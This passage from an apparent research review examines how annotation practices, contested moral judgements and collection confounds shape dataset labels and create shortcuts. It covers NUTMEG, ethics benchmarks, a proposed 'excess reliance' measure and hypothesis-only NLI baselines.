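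Both assumptions are reasonable for a patient's medical history. But suppose four in five annotators find a certain kind of joke harmless and the rest consistently find it insulting. The model will probably label the jokes harmless and rate the dissenting fifth as poor annotators, and more labels of the same kind will only increase its confidence. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach for treating people like noisy sensors, so that pluralism looks like error.

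### A true label for each group

One alternative keeps the idea of error but allows the truth to differ between groups. In the model that Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) propose in *NUTMEG*, item *i* has a separate true label *T*ᵢ,*g* for each group *g* of annotators. An annotator either gives their own group's true label or "spams", which covers carelessness as well as bad faith. Write *c*ⱼ for the probability that annotator *j* is not spamming and *q*ⱼ(*a*) for how often *j* answers *a* when spamming. Then

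P(*j* answers *a* on item *i*) = *c*ⱼ · [*a* = *T*ᵢ,*g*(*j*)] + (1 − *c*ⱼ) · *q*ⱼ(*a*),

where *g*(*j*) is *j*'s group and the square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the example of the jokes, the dissenters can now be good annotators who belong to a group with a different answer.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew every group's true opinion. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. As they increased the share of items on which the groups differed, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model and three related methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinion. NUTMEG recovered most of it, with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotator reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with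 0.58 for MACE, the most similar single-truth model.

Capturing a small group's opinions accurately takes many labels per item. When the minority made up 30 percent of annotators, five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy on its opinions. When it made up 10 percent, even fifteen were too few to reach that accuracy.

On real ratings, the results were mixed. The researchers grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education and trained classifiers to predict each group's labels. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels produced better predictions than majority votes or the raw labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. When the researchers read the offensiveness items, they found disagreements that apparently did not depend on demographic group. Some annotators might call an encouraging remark offensive because it contained a vulgar word, while others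 might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm.

Under the model, there is therefore still one truth within each group, so it helps only if the groups match how annotators disagree. Making the groups smaller doesn't remove the problem. If every annotator were a group of one, any label could be that person's sincere opinion, and a single round of labelling wouldn't be enough to recognise a mistake.

### Ground truths as constructions

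Some researchers object to the idea of a single ground truth even for physical facts. In *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that somebody always has to choose what to observe, which categories to use and who assigns them. Different choices produce different ground truths for the same task.

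In Högberg and colleagues' clearest example, investigators trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 percent of the time. The investigators then assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92 percent of the time. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is the right ground truth until somebody specifies its purpose. People choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide which differences in terrain matter and how much accuracy they need.

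The choice of classes can also determine whether a cue does any harm. Suppose the first model told two kinds of sand apart by the angle of the shadows. With 14 classes, this would cause errors whenever the light changed. If the broader scheme put both kinds of sand in one class, the same cue would do no harm.

Once somebody has fixed the 14 classes, however, a model can still mistake bedrock for sand. In another of the paper's examples, a widely used dataset classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and its compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. The dataset no longer shows which mushrooms this choice affected, but the choice did not change which mushrooms make people ill. Högberg and colleagues show that a label is correct only relative to decisions that its users should know about. Given those decisions, a label can still be wrong.

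### Ethics benchmarks and the realist's reply

For moral labels, it is less clear what would correspond to the mushroom. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark (a dataset with a scoring rule) can measure how ethical a model is. Such a benchmark needs correct answers, so it presupposes that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them (moral realism) and that people can know which are true. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that they are all false.

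Researchers often use surveys as a substitute for moral facts. In the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. LaCroix (2022) objects in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that the answers are facts about what people say they prefer, and that a thought experiment built as a dilemma does not come with a right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that researchers should ask which values a model follows and whose they are. A score on an ethics benchmark then makes sense only relative to stated values.

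A moral realist can reply that people may disagree even when there is a right answer. Two doctors can disagree about a scan although one of them is right, and the same could be true of two people who disagree about an action. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a split vote that there is no single right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni do not make that inference. They leave open whether realism is true, and object that benchmark builders take it for granted.

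Even if moral realism were true, it would give a dataset builder little practical help. When two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, a later test or the course of the illness can show which of them was right. Moral disagreements have no comparable test that both sides would accept, so the labels still record what certain people think.

In the 2025 version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni answer an objection about unicorns. Unicorns do not exist, yet a classifier can learn to tell pictures of them from pictures of horses, so perhaps a classifier could learn morality even if there are no moral facts. They reply that the pictures exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like. Data about morality could at best be accurate about preferences or conventions, and a benchmark built on such data would measure agreement with those conventions. Their reply is compatible with claims about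 people's judgments being true or false, such as "sixty percent of these readers think the poster was at fault", even if there is no fact about whether the poster was at fault.

### An argument that contested judgements have no shortcuts

A sceptic about shortcuts could put the difficulty like this:

1. A shortcut is a cue that leads a model away from the correct label.
2. A contested judgement has no correct label.
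3. So a model cannot take a shortcut on a contested judgement.

The first premise needs correcting, since a shortcut often leads to the correct label. Clever Hans, for example, answered nearly every question correctly as long as the questioner knew the answer. The sceptic should say instead that a shortcut would lead a model to wrong labels if the cue stopped predicting the label. The realist rejects the second premise, but that leaves shortcuts undetectable on contested items, which is hardly better for someone who wants to find them.

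One reply is that annotators agree almost unanimously on many items. For example, all the commenters agreed on some of the everyday dilemmas that Chen and colleagues collected. Researchers could look for shortcuts in such items, treating the majority label as correct, and assume that a model that relies on a cue in clear cases also relies on it in contested ones.

Checking verdicts only in clear cases can miss a shortcut. Suppose a simple classifier adds up weighted words and answers "at fault" when the total is positive. If an apology lowers the total by 0.5, it reverses the verdict on a post with a total of 0.3 but not on a post with a total of 4. The cue can therefore decide many close cases without changing the verdicts in clear ones. Comparing totals instead of verdicts would reveal the same drop of 0.5 in both posts. In a neural network, even this may fail, because a word's effect can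 depend on the rest of the text. Unanimous labels can also reflect a prejudice that the whole panel shares.

A better reply is that people can disagree about the verdict and still agree that a detail is irrelevant. In the story about the sister's dog, some readers think the poster should have taken it in and others don't, but hardly any of them would think that the answer depends on whether the dog is called Max or Bella. If changing the name changes a model's verdict, the model is relying on something that both sides consider irrelevant, and we can say so without settling their disagreement. The name is a shortcut because it is no reason for either verdict, which contradicts the sceptic's first premise.

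But people often disagree about what is relevant. LaCroix and Luccioni describe two well-known cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a switch that diverts it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push somebody off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian who counts only deaths sees no relevant difference, while a follower of Kant may find the difference decisive, because pushing uses a person as a mere means. Most people say they would act only in the first case. The vulgar words in the offensiveness data raise a similar question with less at stake, since some annotators count them as a reason to call a text offensive and others don't. The case of the dog's name can be settled because people agree that the name is irrelevant, but there is no such agreement in these cases.

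The remaining reply is to define a shortcut relative to a stated reference standard, meaning the population, group, rulebook or procedure whose judgements the labels are meant to record. A model takes a shortcut if it relies on a cue more than the standard does. The sceptic's second premise may then be true without ruling out shortcuts, because the definition does not depend on there being a correct label. The drawback is that nothing counts as a shortcut independently of a standard. Any plausible standard gives the same result for the dog's name, but the result for the footbridge depends on which standard is chosen.

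### Excess reliance

The definition becomes measurable if both the model and the standard judge the same items before and after an edit. Let *x*ᵢ be an item and *x*ᵢ′ the same item after an edit that changes only the feature *f*. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's output, such as the probability it gives to "at fault", and let *s*(*x*) be the standard's judgement on the same scale, such as the share of readers who answer "at fault". Over *n* items, the excess reliance on *f* is

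*E*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*m*(*x*ᵢ′) − *m*(*x*ᵢ)] − (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*s*(*x*ᵢ′) − *s*(*x*ᵢ)].

"Excess reliance" combines the idea of comparing an original with its edited version, which underlies counterfactual invariance, and LaCroix and Luccioni's demand that people say whose values they are measuring. It is not an established term.

Suppose researchers delete the apology from a hundred posts. The model's average probability of "at fault" rises from 0.40 to 0.60, while the share of readers who say "at fault" rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The excess reliance is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The apology affects the readers' judgments, so it is a reason by their standard, but it affects the model's output four times as much. This calculation doesn't require deciding whether any of the posters was at fault. If the model's average had not changed, the excess reliance would have been −0.05, meaning that the model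 underuses something the readers take into account.

The average change can hide opposite effects in different posts. If readers find half of the apologies sincere and the other half manipulative, deleting them may raise the share of "at fault" labels in some posts and lower it in others, so that the average change is zero. A model that ignores apologies would then have no excess reliance on them, even though it misses the distinction readers make. Researchers should therefore also compare the changes post by post, or within groups of similar posts.

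The two scales must also mean the same thing, which they may not if the model learned from majority votes. Suppose a detail moves readers only from 45 to 55 percent "at fault". The majority label flips, so a model that had learned the majority labels perfectly would go from 0 to 1, an excess of 0.90 over the readers' shift. Most of that excess comes from the vote, which turned a slight preference into an absolute one, and the model has learned nothing false about its labels.

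The trolley cases show how much depends on the standard. Suppose the probability a model assigns to acting being wrong rises from 0.15 in the switch case to 0.70 in the footbridge case, a change of 0.55. These numbers and the standards below are invented.

| Reference standard | Change in the standard's judgement | Excess reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A utilitarian who counts only deaths | 0 | 0.55 |
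| A group in which 20 percent object to the switch and 70 percent to the push | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A Kantian who permits the switch and forbids the push | 1 | −0.45 |

The same behaviour can count as a large shortcut, almost no shortcut, or too little attention to something important, depending on how relevant people think the feature is. Excess reliance does not resolve that dispute, but it shows exactly where the dispute enters. Two people who disagree about the footbridge can still agree on all the numbers.

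Another objection is that people's verdicts respond to things they would themselves call irrelevant. Philosophers use trolleys partly for this reason. Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, was writing about abortion, and LaCroix and Luccioni note that people bring fewer prior convictions to trolleys. If readers judge the same act more harshly when the wording is colder, a model that copies them exactly has zero excess reliance on the wording. The measure then shows only that the model is no worse than its readers, which may not be good enough. The remedy is to compare the model with a standard that the wording does not affect.

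### Four reference standards

Using one person's judgement as the standard leaves no doubt about whose judgement it is, but that person may not label the same item the same way each time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions, even though the expert had devised the scheme. This was one reader doing an unusual task with only the functions' names as guidance, so the figures may not carry over to moral verdicts. Still, a person who changes a label after an item is edited may simply have changed their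 mind. A study that uses one person as the standard should therefore also ask them about unedited items twice.

When the reference is a group's label distribution, *s*(*x*) is the share of members who give a label, and a contested item is one where that share is near a half. The group has to be large enough to measure a change in the share. If *n* different people judge each version of an item and the true share *p* is about a half, the standard error of the change between two versions is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 0.32 for five people and 0.10 for fifty. Averaging over a hundred items divides these errors by ten if the answers are independent. Five readers per version can therefore support a claim about a feature's average effect, but provide very little evidence about any one item. Gruber and colleagues describe a label that would show this uncertainty by storing a curve over the plausible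 shares instead of a single share such as 0.7. A distribution also records the group's prejudices along with its reasons, and it depends on who is in the group.

A written rulebook works best for the features its writers thought of. It can exclude a prejudice by stating, for example, that dialect must not affect a toxicity label. The standard's change is then zero, and no one needs to collect judgements to find that out. When the rules do not mention a feature, someone has to interpret them, and interpretations vary. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of data workers in which the meanings of labels were "malleable, changeable, and negotiable". LaCroix and Luccioni point out that even a rule as short as "maximise utility" leaves open whose utility counts.

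Judgement after reflection means what people would say once they had considered whether the edited feature ought to matter. A researcher could show them both versions side by side and let them revise their answers. Someone who had judged the coldly worded story more harshly would probably judge the two versions alike after seeing that only the wording had changed, but might still judge the push differently from the switch. This standard addresses the objection about framing most directly, and a moral realist might regard such judgements as the best available evidence of the truth. They are also the hardest to obtain, because seeing two versions together pressures people to be consistent, which could make them disown a reason they really hold. People may also still disagree after reflection, as the long argument between utilitarians and Kantians suggests, so the result may be another distribution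 of judgements.

Measuring a model against two standards can show where a shortcut came from. Suppose that rewriting comments in African-American English raises the model's average toxicity score by 0.12 and the share of annotators who say "toxic" by 0.10, while under the rulebook the rewriting should make no difference. The model's excess reliance is then 0.02 against the annotators and 0.12 against the rulebook. The model is only slightly more biased than the people who labelled its training data, so a developer who wanted to remove the bias would do better to change the labels than to look for a fault in the training.

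## Confounds that enter when labels are collected

A developer who traces a bias to the labels still has to find out how it got there. The annotators may hold the bias themselves, but the labelling task can also introduce it. The same people can give different labels when the question is reworded, an answer option is removed or the batch of items changes.

### The paths to a recorded label

An annotator reads an item and a question about it, usually with instructions and sometimes with examples, and picks one of the available answers. Their beliefs and knowledge affect the choice. So may whatever they saw beforehand, such as earlier items or a model's suggestion. One can write this as

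*y*ᵢⱼ = *g*(*x*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, *q*, *o*, *h*ᵢⱼ),

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that annotator *j* would give to item *i*, *x*ᵢ is the item, *a*ⱼ is everything the annotator brings to it, *q* is the question with its instructions, *o* is the set of possible answers, and *h*ᵢⱼ is what the annotator saw before answering.

The formula leaves out assignment, meaning who labels which item, because assignment determines which answers end up in the dataset but does not change what anybody would answer. Thousands of people could label a post, but a project typically collects labels from only a handful of them.

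An influence that affects all items equally shifts the overall level of the labels. If a question makes annotators harsher about everything, for example, more posts get the label "at fault" regardless of topic. An influence that affects some items more than others makes the labels correlate with a cue, which a model can then learn.

### How assignment can make a topic look blameworthy

Suppose a project collects verdicts on 100 posts about loans and 100 about weddings. Half of its annotators are strict and answer "at fault" 60 percent of the time. The other half are lenient and do so 30 percent of the time. Each group's rate is the same for both topics, but the annotators choose their own batches, and the strict ones mostly choose loans.

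| | Loan posts | Wedding posts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels from strict annotators | 80% | 20% |
| Share of labels from lenient annotators | 20% | 80% |
| "At fault" labels | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36% |
| "At fault" labels if assignment were random | 45% | 45% |

The loan posts get 18 percentage points more blame, although no annotator judged loans more harshly than weddings. This false gap equals the difference in the strict annotators' share of the labels (0.8 − 0.2) times the difference in strictness (0.6 − 0.3). Collecting more labels in the same way does not shrink it. A majority vote can widen it. If every post is equally debatable and three annotators drawn from these mixes vote on each, 56 percent of the loan posts are labelled "at fault", compared with 30 percent of the wedding posts.

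The project can correct for this confound if it recorded who labelled each post, because within either group of annotators the two topics receive the same amount of blame. But if the strict annotators had labelled all the loan posts and none of the wedding posts, nobody could tell from the labels whether the topic was blameworthy or the annotators were strict.

### Dialect and the annotators' beliefs

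Toxicity labels are a real case in which confounds may enter by several overlapping paths. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used the words of each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African-American English, then compared this estimate with the labels in two widely used datasets. The estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. These correlations alone do not show that annotators misjudged the dialect. The first dataset was collected by searching Twitter for terms from a hate-speech database, and that search may have affected which tweets in the dialect were included.

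To isolate the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues had three separate groups of workers relabel 1,351 of the tweets. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect, and the researchers encouraged the third to consider the author's likely race. Workers rated whether the tweet could offend anyone, from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). For tweets in African-American English, the average rating was 0.55 in the first group and 0.44 in each of the others.

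The text was the same in all three conditions, so the tweets cannot explain the drop. The extra information may have helped workers understand words that are friendly in the dialect, or it may have made them wary of seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

The effect of annotators' beliefs is harder to isolate because beliefs can't be assigned at random. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate the same 15 posts, so differences between their ratings could not come from differences in what they read. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57.

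The links were much weaker for dialect. Scores on the same scale had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating posts in African-American English as racist, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts. A panel balanced by race may therefore still be unbalanced in the beliefs that affect its labels.

### Examples that annotators copy

When annotators write the items themselves, as they did for many inference datasets, instructions can shape the items as well as the answers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked for repeated wording in 14 language benchmarks. On average, 73 percent of the examples in the instructions followed a single pattern, and so did about 61 percent of the items crowd workers then wrote. In one set of questions about event duration, all three examples used "how long", and so did 88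 percent of the workers' questions.

People often use "how long" to ask about duration anyway, so Parmar and colleagues tested how much the examples increased its use. They asked graduate students to write questions from the instructions, with or without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the questions written with examples and 38 percent of those written without. In a second task, the dominant pattern appeared in 32 percent with examples and 8 percent without. The test had only ten participants, so these percentages are rough, but the difference was large in both tasks.

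The same copying could affect moral data. If every example of wrongdoing in the instructions involves a lie, workers will probably write about lies, and the word "lied" will predict the label "wrong" more strongly than it would in stories written without such examples.

### Factual questions in place of normative ones

A company that enforces a dress code might ask annotators whether an outfit shows a lot of skin, and count every "yes" as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this produces the same labels as asking directly whether the outfit breaks the code. They wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule forbade three features and was applied to 2,000 images or texts. In the factual condition, 20 people said which features an item had, without seeing the rule,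 and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, 20 people read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The difference between conditions was clearest on items that annotators disagreed about. Of all the meals, 38 percent received significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 63 percent of the meals on which annotators in the factual condition had disagreed substantially.

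Part of the gap could arise because errors on individual features accumulate. An annotator who wrongly ticks each absent feature 10 percent of the time has three chances to do so, and will report a false violation for 27 percent of harmless items. However, people in the normative condition were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. The gap also remained when the researchers told the factual group about the setting, such as that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm somebody.

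Because of this difference, models trained on the factual labels wrongly reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was comparable to replacing 20 to 40 percent of the training labels with noise. A moral dataset would have the same problem if its builders asked "Did he lie?" and recorded every "yes" as "wrong". It would label Tom's behavior as wrong when he misled the man who was following his sister.

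### Answers that annotators cannot give

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) gathered 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Users chose between two outcomes, so they could not say that a feature such as gender should not count.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and the UK to one of two versions of a survey about whom an autonomous vehicle should save. When the only options were to save men or to save women, 87.7 percent chose women. When the survey also included the option of treating both groups equally, 97.9 percent chose equal treatment.

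The wording of the new option may have increased support for it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the first two options used the word "kill" and the third did not. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car decided whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, according to the reply, though 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

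Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 users who set a slider for each feature, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equality was the most common setting for gender but not for age, where users still preferred to save the young. The sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices only for social status. They are not neutral evidence either, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's previous decisions. Nearly everyone moved at least one, but a starting point can influence where people stop.

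The two methods therefore agree about gender more than the 87.7 percent suggests. A forced choice records only which option someone picks, so a person who would rather ignore gender but picks women when pressed counts the same as someone with a firm preference. A dataset of forced choices doesn't record whether people agree that a feature is irrelevant, so researchers lose one way to identify shortcuts on contested items.

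### Earlier questions, conversations and suggested labels

The order of questions sometimes affects the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a study by Simon and Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. In Balagopalan and colleagues' own experiment, judging the violation before or after the facts made no significant difference. Their rules were short and their items simple, so this result may not extend to a long moral story.

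The software that annotators use can similarly influence their labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, studied 104 people who labelled ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, 60 of them had a short conversation with a language model about their own experience, which the software turned into a first-person summary. The other 44 labelled the posts without this step. On a five-point scale of harm, the average rating was 3.12 with the conversation and 2.78 without it.

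The two groups behind those averages were also assigned different mixes of posts. The immigration posts went to 60 percent of the people who had the conversation but only 45 percent of those who did not, so some of the gap could come from the topic. Comparing the ratings post by post avoids this problem and shows the same pattern, with 25 of the 30 posts rated more harmful after the conversation.

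Munir and colleagues concede that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They argue against this because the conversation also made the ratings more varied, whereas pressure towards one answer should have made them more alike. This rules out pressure that affected everyone equally, but not pressure that only some participants felt.

Suggested labels influence workers more directly. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues report that workers who check a model's labels are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. Workers can also use models without the project's knowledge. Shvets cites a study in which 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks.

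Showing annotators a model's suggested labels can hide the shortcuts that researchers are looking for. Suppose a model treats apologies as a sign of innocence, and annotators who see its suggestions often accept them. Their labels will then also change when researchers delete the apology, so the model's excess reliance on apologies, measured against those labels, will look small. The reference judgements therefore have to come from people who have not seen the model's answer.

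### A few items that produce the whole result

Even with careful questions, the choice of items can create a pattern that no single item shows. Greene and colleagues (2001) timed people's judgments of moral dilemmas and found that people took longer to approve of "personal" harms, such as pushing someone off a footbridge, than to disapprove of them. They took this as evidence that approval requires deliberate reasoning to overcome an emotional reaction.

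McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, reanalysed the dilemmas individually. Several described a personal harm with no good reason for it, which people quickly disapproved of. In the dilemmas where the harm would save more lives, the difference in response time disappeared.

In an invented example, twenty people judge ten dilemmas. In eight of them, half approve and half disapprove, and everyone takes six seconds. In the other two, everyone disapproves and takes three seconds. The average approval takes six seconds and the average disapproval five, even though approval and disapproval took the same time in every dilemma that received both. Researchers can avoid this confound by calculating the difference within each item first, then checking whether it remains when they leave out any one item.

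In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted that the original result was an artifact but argued that other evidence supports the theory. In a later experiment, his team used only dilemmas with a real conflict and gave participants a distracting task. The task slowed judgements in favour of saving more lives but not judgements against doing so, and the effect also appeared in an analysis by item. The flawed items had undermined one piece of evidence for the theory but had not shown that the theory was false.

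### Own views or a rulebook

Some of these influences are confounds only for certain purposes. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) recommends that dataset builders choose between two approaches. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own views, which suits a project that studies opinions. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written policy, which suits a company that wants to enforce one.

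| Influence on the label | If annotators give their own views | If annotators apply a rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator finds swearing offensive | Part of what the project measures | A confound, unless the rules count swearing |
| The panel includes few older people | A confound if the labels should represent the public | Less serious, but the panel may share a blind spot |
| Examples in the instructions suggest an answer | A confound | Legitimate if they illustrate the rule |
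| An annotator misreads a post | An error | An error |

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt that a tweet was hateful. Another applied detailed guidelines. The third judged whether a tweet met "the criteria for hate speech", with only a short definition as guidance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement within each group was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

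The third group matters most for existing datasets. Its question sounded like a request to apply a rule, but its members agreed no more than the people who gave their own opinions, and they disagreed about similar tweets. Someone who saw only the question might mistake these personal opinions for applications of a policy. The second group's high agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but people could also apply biased guidelines consistently.

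*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item, a link that most projects lose. Items that match no guideline then show where annotators had to rely on their own judgement. Balagopalan and colleagues add that a question about a rulebook can still be factual, such as whether a comment fits a definition of hate speech. Projects that need to know whether a comment breaks a policy should ask annotators exactly that question.

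### Designs that separate the paths

The loan project could draw the annotators for each post at random from its whole pool. Strict and lenient annotators would then be equally likely to see either topic, and the false gap would disappear on average. The project should also record which posts annotators skip, because self-selection may return if skipping is allowed.

Random assignment can still produce uneven panels by chance, especially with few labels per item. A crossed design prevents this by having every group label every item. In a second experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues gave each of 571 posts to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. This took 3,426 ratings, whereas having all 173 participants rate every post would have taken almost 99,000. If the labels should represent a population, the builders must then weight the groups:

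*s*(*x*) = Σ*g* *w**g* *s**g*(*x*),

where *s**g*(*x*) is the share of group *g* that gives a label to item *x*, and *w**g* is the group's share of the population. A simple average of the six ratings would give each of the three groups a third of the weight, whatever its real size.

Asking annotators the same question twice shows how often their labels change through inconsistency alone. The project could return a tenth of the posts to the same annotators several weeks later, when they are less likely to remember their answers. If 12 percent of labels change when the question stays the same, and 14 percent change when the project rewords it, the new wording probably had little effect.

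To test whether a question's wording affects the labels, dataset builders can write several versions and give each annotator one at random. Suppose annotators blame the poster more often in loan posts than in wedding posts when asked "Is the poster at fault?", but not when asked "Did the poster do anything wrong?" The apparent effect of the topic then depends on the wording. Builders can test for the other confounds in the same way, by shuffling the order of posts, offering an additional answer to a random half of the annotators, or withholding a model's suggestions from a random half.

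These steps leave one problem, which is that features occur together in the posts themselves. People who write about loans may apologise less often than people who write about weddings. A conjoint experiment deals with this by building stories from features that it draws independently at random, such as the topic, whether the poster apologises, and whether the other party is a friend or a sibling. The effect of a feature *f* is

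P("at fault" | *f* present) − P("at fault" | *f* absent),

averaged over all the combinations of the other features. With independent draws, apologies are equally common in loan stories and wedding stories, so they cannot create a difference between the topics.

The Moral Machine used this method to study nine features at once, which was possible because it had an enormous number of users. Smaller surveys can study only a few, because the number of responses required grows exponentially with the number of features. Random combinations can also produce stories that nobody would write, so effects measured on them may not carry over to real posts. Varying the features also doesn't remove confounds that enter by the other paths. For example, the Moral Machine's users still had no way to answer that gender should not count.

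## Finding cues that predict the labels

Most researchers use labels that somebody else collected, so they can't randomise the annotators or reword the question. They can still look for traces of the collection process in the data. One way is to train a model on only part of each item and see how well it predicts the label. Another is to count how often each word occurs with each label. Both methods work even if nobody knows which labels are correct, because a cue can predict both correct and incorrect labels.

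### Guessing from half of an item

The first sentence of an inference item is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Nobody should be able to tell whether "It is raining" follows from a premise they have not seen. To test whether a model can, researchers remove the premises from the training and test sets and train a new model on the hypotheses alone. If the hypotheses contain no cues to the labels, this partial-input baseline should do no better than always guessing the most frequent label.

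In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on SNLI, a large corpus whose premises are photo captions, using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It predicted the label correctly 67.0 percent of the time, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI, which covers more genres, the classifier scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent on two test sets, compared with about 35 percent for the most frequent label.

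*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, its model did better than always guessing the most frequent label. The table shows five of the ten.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis alone | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
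| SPR | Software filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK | Rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The words that gave the labels away in SNLI suggest how the workers wrote.

| Label | Telling words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Follows | "animal", "instrument", "outdoors", "least" | Make a detail vaguer, for example by turning a dog into an animal |
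| Neither | "tall", "sad", "favorite", "because" | Add a detail or motive that the premise does not mention |
| Contradicts | "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" | Deny that anyone is there, or say that the active people in the photo are asleep |

In the data that Poliak and colleagues examined, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Length was also a cue: about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words had the label "neither". Some cues probably came from SNLI's instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a hypothesis that follows from the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". Both "animal" and "outdoors" became predictive words.

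Even the most telling words were rare, so the classifier must have combined many small cues. Some of these were phrases. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found that 85.2 percent of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They collected such phrases of up to three words, allowing gaps between the words, and trained a classifier on these alone. It scored 64.4 percent on SNLI, close to the 67.2 percent scored by a classifier given the whole hypothesis.

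Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. A hypothesis-only classifier scored between 86 and 96 percent on the text the models wrote, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. A classifier that used only the presence or absence of ten words exceeded 60 percent. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, typically to contradict a premise in which people were doing something else. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, whereas many projects would remove some of this repetition.

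### What the baseline proves

A strong partial-input baseline shows that a model could get many labels right without the missing part, but the cue may still be legitimate. In SPR, hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". People can guess without the premise that the first is true and the second false, because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues accept that this is world knowledge, although it makes the dataset a poor test of whether a model uses the premise.

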